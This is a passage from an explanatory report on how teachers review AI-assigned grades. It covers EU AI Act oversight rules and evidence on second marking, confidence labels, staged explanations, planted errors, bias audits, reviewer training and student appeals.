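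The main rule on reviewers is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*). Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, reverse that output in any particular case and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

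Awareness and the power to override would not have prevented the errors in the Greek experiment. Teachers could replace the proposed 5 with any grade, and on average they were neutral or doubtful about AI grading. But when the AI's grade was too harsh, about half of the error remained after they checked it.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system, which for an AI grader would usually be the school, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. So the Act requires a trained person who can override the AI, but neither article requires the school to find out how many errors that person catches. Article 14 requires two people to verify a result separately only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, so it does not require a second marker for a grade.

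Technical standards could still require a test of reviewers. The law now requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for standards covering these articles. A standard could define "effectively" by the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, or it could require only an on-screen warning.

### A later start and a softer training duty

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because of delays in preparing the standards and in setting up national bodies to check compliance. The duties for Annex III systems will now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Schools in the EU therefore have 16 more months to use AI graders before Articles 14 and 26 apply to them.

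The same law weakened the Act's requirement that every organisation using AI ensure its staff have enough AI literacy. Organisations must now only take measures to support the development of that literacy, and they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", according to the new wording reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament and the Council reasoned that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller ones most. A school could probably meet the new requirement by giving its staff a general talk about chatbots.

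The amendments did not change Article 26, so from December 2027 a school that uses a high-risk AI grader will still need reviewers with the necessary training. The article does not specify what training is necessary to check an AI's marks, and there is little evidence on this.

### Alternatives to glancing at a finished grade

In the simplest form of review, a teacher looks at the AI's grade and approves or changes it. The table lists the main alternatives and the evidence on each.

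| Form of review | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Marking before seeing the AI's score | Studies of examiners re-marking each other's work, and one experiment with trainee teachers |
| Two independent marks, with a third when they differ | Long use in examinations, but not in the classroom trials of AI feedback |
| Checking only the grades the AI is unsure about | One company's figures, and 14 teachers' reactions to confidence labels |
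| Explanations in stages | One experiment with the same 14 teachers |
| Planted errors | Experiments, but not as a routine check in schools |
| Audits of grades by student group | Research on AI graders, but not on whether school audits work |
| Training in checking AI marks | Recommendations only |
| Student appeals | Records from state and national examinations |

### Marking first

Hiding the AI's score until the teacher has marked the essay should prevent anchoring on that score. Studies of examiners support this, since second markers who couldn't see the first mark gave marks that differed from it more. The experiment where trainee teachers predicted students' final grades found no benefit from having them make their own prediction first, but it was a weak test.

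At least one product already lets instructors hide the AI's grade. *Pensieve Grader* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes this setting in a platform for marking handwritten university work in science, mathematics and computing. The paper reports how accurate the AI is, but not whether instructors mark differently when they use the setting.

A teacher who marks every essay before seeing the AI's score saves no scoring time. Marking only a random sample first takes less time. At ten minutes each, 120 essays would take 20 hours, and a sample of 24 would take four. The sample would show whether the AI was consistently too harsh or too generous, which the teacher could then correct, but it would not protect the other 96 students from AI errors on their own essays.

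Teachers who mark first also have to settle the final score after seeing the AI's. If they usually move to the AI's score, marking first gives the school useful data but does little to protect the student.

### A second marker and a third

A school could copy the examination boards' system of two independent marks, with a third for large disagreements, and use the AI as one of the first two markers. The teacher would mark the essay without seeing the AI's score. If the two scores differed by more than one point, a colleague who had seen neither would also mark the essay.

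The colleague's workload would depend heavily on whether the AI's scores were too high or too low overall. Suppose the gap between the AI's score and the teacher's has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the AI also averages 0.9 points too low, as GPT-4o did on the American essays at Educational Testing Service, about 23% of essays would need a third mark. Correcting that offset first would cut the share to about 6%. Both percentages assume that the gaps follow a bell curve. Because the difference is so large, a school should measure the offset before it recruits the colleague.

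A third marker never sees the essays on which the first two agree, even if both are wrong. Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) give some idea of how common this is in *Smarter Together*. They built an AI grader for Geniebook, an education company in Singapore, and tested it on 2,000 answers to primary school maths questions worth one to four marks. Two teachers independently marked each answer for a human comparison, and a senior teacher settled their disagreements. Two teachers also marked each answer for the reference marks, but a senior teacher verified every mark.

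The human marks matched the reference on 97.4% of one-mark questions but only 72.2% of four-mark questions. Among four-mark answers that deserved no marks, 60% received at least one. Some mismatches may be mistakes by the senior teacher who settled disagreements, and the teachers were doing their ordinary work, possibly in a hurry. But in many cases two teachers probably made the same mistake, which is worrying for essays, where the standard is less clear than in primary maths.

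Matching totals can also hide a disagreement. In a workshop that Uma and colleagues held with five teachers, two teachers each took one mark off an answer, one for missing units and the other for both missing units and poor presentation. The first teacher then gave full marks to another answer that had the units but the same fault in presentation, which a senior teacher ruled was wrong. The researchers' system therefore compares two AI markers on each criterion and sends the answer to a third model if they differ on any, even when the totals match. Schools with an analytic rubric could apply the same rule to a teacher and an AI.

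Using AI for all three roles is cheap but has limits. In Uma and colleagues' tests, a second AI marker raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and a third by another 1.2, but accuracy fell with more than three. The markers were copies of the same model, and the model settling disagreements did not always notice when both had made the same initial mistake. Corsi and colleagues found shared errors even among models from three different companies.

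### Checking only the doubtful grades

A teacher could save much more time by checking only the grades likely to be wrong. Pensieve labels each AI grade as high, medium or low confidence and lets the instructor decide which ones to review. The company reports that high-confidence grades were 95.4% accurate overall, ranging from 93.5% in mathematics to 97.5% in chemistry, and that the platform cut grading time by an average of 65%.

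The 65% seems to come from a formula, not a stopwatch:

time with the AI = t × (N − c)

Here t is the average time to grade one answer, N is the number of answers, and c is the number of high-confidence answers that the AI graded correctly. The instructor is supposed to review all the low-confidence answers and the roughly 5% of high-confidence answers that the AI graded incorrectly. But the instructor can't know which 5% those are without checking the high-confidence answers too, which would use up much of the time saved.

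The instructor could instead release every high-confidence grade unchecked. If c is 65% of the answers and high-confidence grades are 95.4% accurate, about 68% of all answers have a high-confidence grade. Among 1,000 answers, about 681 grades would go unchecked, and about 31 of those would be wrong. A department might accept this for homework, especially as human markers also make mistakes, but it should know how many errors to expect before it uses the method for exams.

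The accuracy figure may also be too favourable. Yang and colleagues compared the AI's grades with instructors' grades, but the paper does not separate instructors who could see the AI's grade from those who had hidden it. Seeing the AI's grade could have anchored instructors to it and raised the agreement.

Routing grades by confidence works only if the confidence labels separate right grades from wrong ones. On university psychology assignments, Corsi and colleagues found that models' stated confidence carried no useful information. Uma and colleagues cite earlier work in which 22% of the AI's scoring mistakes came with high confidence. Pensieve's figures suggest that labels can work better for science and maths answers, but its paper doesn't report accuracy for low-confidence grades, so readers can't tell how much more accurate the high-confidence ones are.

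### Explanations in stages

In the experiment on tutors' praise, ordinary written explanations made people defer more to the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Uma and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation on 14 primary maths teachers with an average of 12 years' experience. A staged explanation showed the marking guideline the AI had used, the rubric, and the AI's reasons for each step of the mark. A summary gave only the main reasons for deducting marks. Both came with a label of high or low confidence.

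Each teacher worked through 32 new questions, half with staged explanations and half with summaries, and had 15 minutes for each half. For each question, they could mark the answer themselves or look at the AI's mark and then accept or change it. The table covers the cases in which they looked at the AI's mark.

| Explanation and confidence label | Wrong AI marks overturned | Right AI marks kept |
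|---|---|---|
| Staged, high | 57% | 95% |
| Staged, low | 62% | 86% |
| Summary, high | 64% | 87% |
| Summary, low | 69% | 64% |

The researchers summarise the results with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of wrong marks that teachers overturned divided by the share of right marks they overturned. A higher ratio makes a teacher's change stronger evidence that the AI was wrong. Uma and colleagues report ratios of 11.5 for staged explanations and 4.6 for summaries.

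Staged explanations had the better ratio because teachers overturned fewer of the correct marks, though they also overturned slightly fewer of the wrong ones. When wrong marks came with a high-confidence label and a staged explanation, teachers left 43% of those they looked at unchanged. One teacher's comment, "AI is using the correct rubric and guideline here", suggests why, since a mark can cite the correct rule and still misapply it.

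The pooled ratios of 11.5 and 4.6 are also hard to reconcile with the separate results. If high-confidence and low-confidence labels were about equally common, the table implies ratios of about 6 and just under 3. The pooled ratios would require nearly all the right marks to have a high-confidence label, which doesn't fit a study that balanced its questions by confidence and by whether the AI was right. Staged explanations are still about twice as diagnostic by either calculation.

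This likelihood ratio is the d/f from the earlier calculation of when review helps. For a right-or-wrong judgement, review improves an AI's accuracy only if that accuracy is below r/(r + 1), where r is the ratio. With the published ratios, the limit is 92% for staged explanations and 82% for summaries. With the recalculated ratios, it is about 86% and 73%. All four limits are higher than those for the people who judged tutors' praise.

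Geniebook's grader matched the reference on 98.4% of one-mark answers and 84.0% of four-mark answers. Even with staged explanations, teachers like these would probably make the one-mark results worse. They might improve the four-mark results, but only if they usually replaced a wrong mark with the right one, which is harder when there are five possible marks. A school might do better to release the simplest marks unreviewed and have its teachers concentrate on the longer answers.

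These figures are rough because the sample is small. Fourteen teachers and 32 questions give 448 judgements, or at most 112 for each row of the table. If half of the AI's marks were right, the 95% in the first row means that teachers wrongly overturned about three marks, and one or two more would have changed the ratio considerably. The teachers worked for Geniebook, which also funded the research and employs two of the three researchers.

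The confidence labels strongly affected teachers' decisions. With staged explanations, teachers accepted the AI's mark without re-marking in 84% of cases with a high label and 48% with a low one. Because the researchers balanced the questions, the labels were probably little or no guide to whether a mark was right. The study therefore shows how readily teachers follow a label, but not how much they would gain from an accurate one. One teacher asked, "If your AI isn't 100% accurate, how is its confidence accurate?"

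Staged explanations added little work. Teachers rated the workload almost the same for both kinds of explanation (3.32 and 3.27 out of 10). On three- and four-mark questions, teachers who overturned the AI's mark took 15 to 20 seconds longer with a summary than with a staged explanation.

Uma and colleagues suggest showing staged explanations by default when confidence is high, and asking teachers "are you sure?" if they try to overturn a high-confidence mark. This would reduce the number of correct marks that teachers wrongly change. It would probably also discourage them from correcting errors in high-confidence marks, where they already caught the fewest. Nobody has tested the prompt with teachers.

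Goulas and colleagues, who ran the Greek experiment, registered a larger trial of explanations for AI grades in September 2025. They hoped to recruit 1,500 teachers to grade short examples of student work. A teacher would see no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with some context about the task and a one-sentence rationale. Some of the AI grades would be deliberately wrong. The trial was due to end in January 2026, but the registry showed no results in March.

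The study can test whether the extra information helps teachers tell accurate grades from inaccurate ones. But it combines the context with the rationale, so if teachers do better, the researchers won't know which of the two helped. A one-sentence rationale is also closer to Geniebook's summaries than to its staged explanations.

### Planted errors

A school could test whether its teachers catch AI grading errors by planting some, since override rates don't show this. The software would occasionally mix a grade that two markers had already agreed was wrong in with the ordinary AI grades, and record whether the teacher changed it. It would also include grades the markers had agreed were right, to measure how often the teacher wrongly changes them.

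The Greek experiment, the tutoring experiment and the Geniebook study all used AI grades or labels that the researchers knew to be wrong, so the method works for research. Uma and colleagues recommend, but did not test, a version for training in which teachers practise finding and correcting AI errors, much as pilots practise for autopilot failures.

Measuring how well one teacher catches errors takes more planted errors than a school could easily supply. With 20 planted errors, an estimated catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and reducing that to 10 points takes about 100 errors. A school or exam board would have to pool results across teachers, which would show how well its review works overall but not which teachers need help.

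The software must also remove every planted grade before a student sees it. Teachers would need to know about the practice in advance, which might make them more careful than usual. That would benefit a school, which wants better checking as well as an accurate measurement. Planted errors could also help keep reviewers alert when a good AI grader makes mistakes so rarely that they might stop expecting them.

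### Checking grades by group

Teachers can't detect a small bias against one group of students by reviewing essays one at a time, however carefully, so someone has to compare results across many essays. Uma and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying an AI grader report its accuracy separately for different groups of learners. A school would need independent human marks to do this, because a difference in average grades could come from either the AI or the students' work.

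It would also need to know which group each student belongs to, and European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act make this easier. Under a new Article 4a, an organisation that uses a high-risk system may exceptionally process such data to detect bias, if the check is strictly necessary and can't be done with other data, including anonymised data. It must protect the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The article doesn't oblige schools to check for bias, but developers of high-risk systems must have practices for finding and correcting it.

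Software that looks for odd patterns in past grades could help people catch grading errors. In the European Commission's example, a teacher who has always given high grades for an assignment suddenly gives low grades to a group of students who completed it in the same way. The tool flags the change and a person investigates. If a school adopted an AI grader that was harsher than its teachers, and the teachers accepted its scores, such a tool might flag the drop in grades. But it would probably miss a bias that the teachers and the AI shared, because the grading pattern wouldn't change.

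Another trial by members of the Greek research team, *Teacher Biases and AI*, will test whether AI support changes teachers' own bias. Under the registered plan, each of 3,000 teachers will mark one real, handwritten piece of student work with a randomly assigned name on it. A third will work alone, a third will have an ordinary chatbot, and a third will have an assistant that the researchers have set up to be either fair or harsh. The planned end date was 10 July 2026, and the registry entry had no results in April.

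The trial may be too small to answer its most interesting question, which is whether the assistants change bias, measured by the gap between names. If it uses two names and splits the teachers evenly, it could reliably detect only changes of about 0.25 standard deviations or more with the ordinary chatbot, and about 0.3 or more with the fair assistant. The trial also has no lenient assistant, so it can't repeat the Greek comparison between harsh and lenient errors.

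### Training reviewers

Article 26 and the Greek researchers both call for training, but none of the grading experiments compared teachers who had learned to check AI with teachers who had not. The Geniebook study came closest. In its warm-up, all 14 teachers saw eight questions with the AI's marks and explanations, then learned the correct marks. Because every teacher did this, the study can't show whether it helped. Even after the warm-up, the teachers left 31% to 43% of the wrong marks they reviewed unchanged.

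Researchers could easily test whether practice helps teachers catch wrong AI marks. They could randomly give half of a group of teachers an hour of practice on AI marks with immediate answers, then compare how many wrong marks each half overturned and how many correct ones it changed. They would need to measure both, because a course of only AI failures might lead teachers to distrust every mark, which could do more harm than good if the AI is right 95% of the time. They would also need to repeat the test months later, since vendors change their models and teachers' habits fade.

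Training with single essays could teach teachers to notice a comment that doesn't address the argument or a mark given for a keyword. To notice scores that bunch in the middle or run half a point too high, they also need to learn to look at the results for a whole class.

### Appeals by students

Students have the strongest reason to look closely at a grade, and appeals take up staff time only when students make them. Uma and colleagues recommend that schools tell students when AI has helped to mark their work and let them challenge the result. They also warn that schools must set aside enough teacher time to handle the challenges.

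Records from Texas and Estonia show that appeals find some wrong marks. But appeals find almost none of the marks that are too high, and they depend on students knowing enough to object.

The person who hears an appeal can also be anchored by the AI's score and reasons. One Geniebook teacher liked staged explanations because, if a parent appealed, the teacher could show exactly where the mark came from. Such explanations make wrong marks easier to defend as well as correct ones. Someone who re-marks the essay without seeing the AI's score or reasons would give the student a more independent second opinion, but would have to mark it from scratch.
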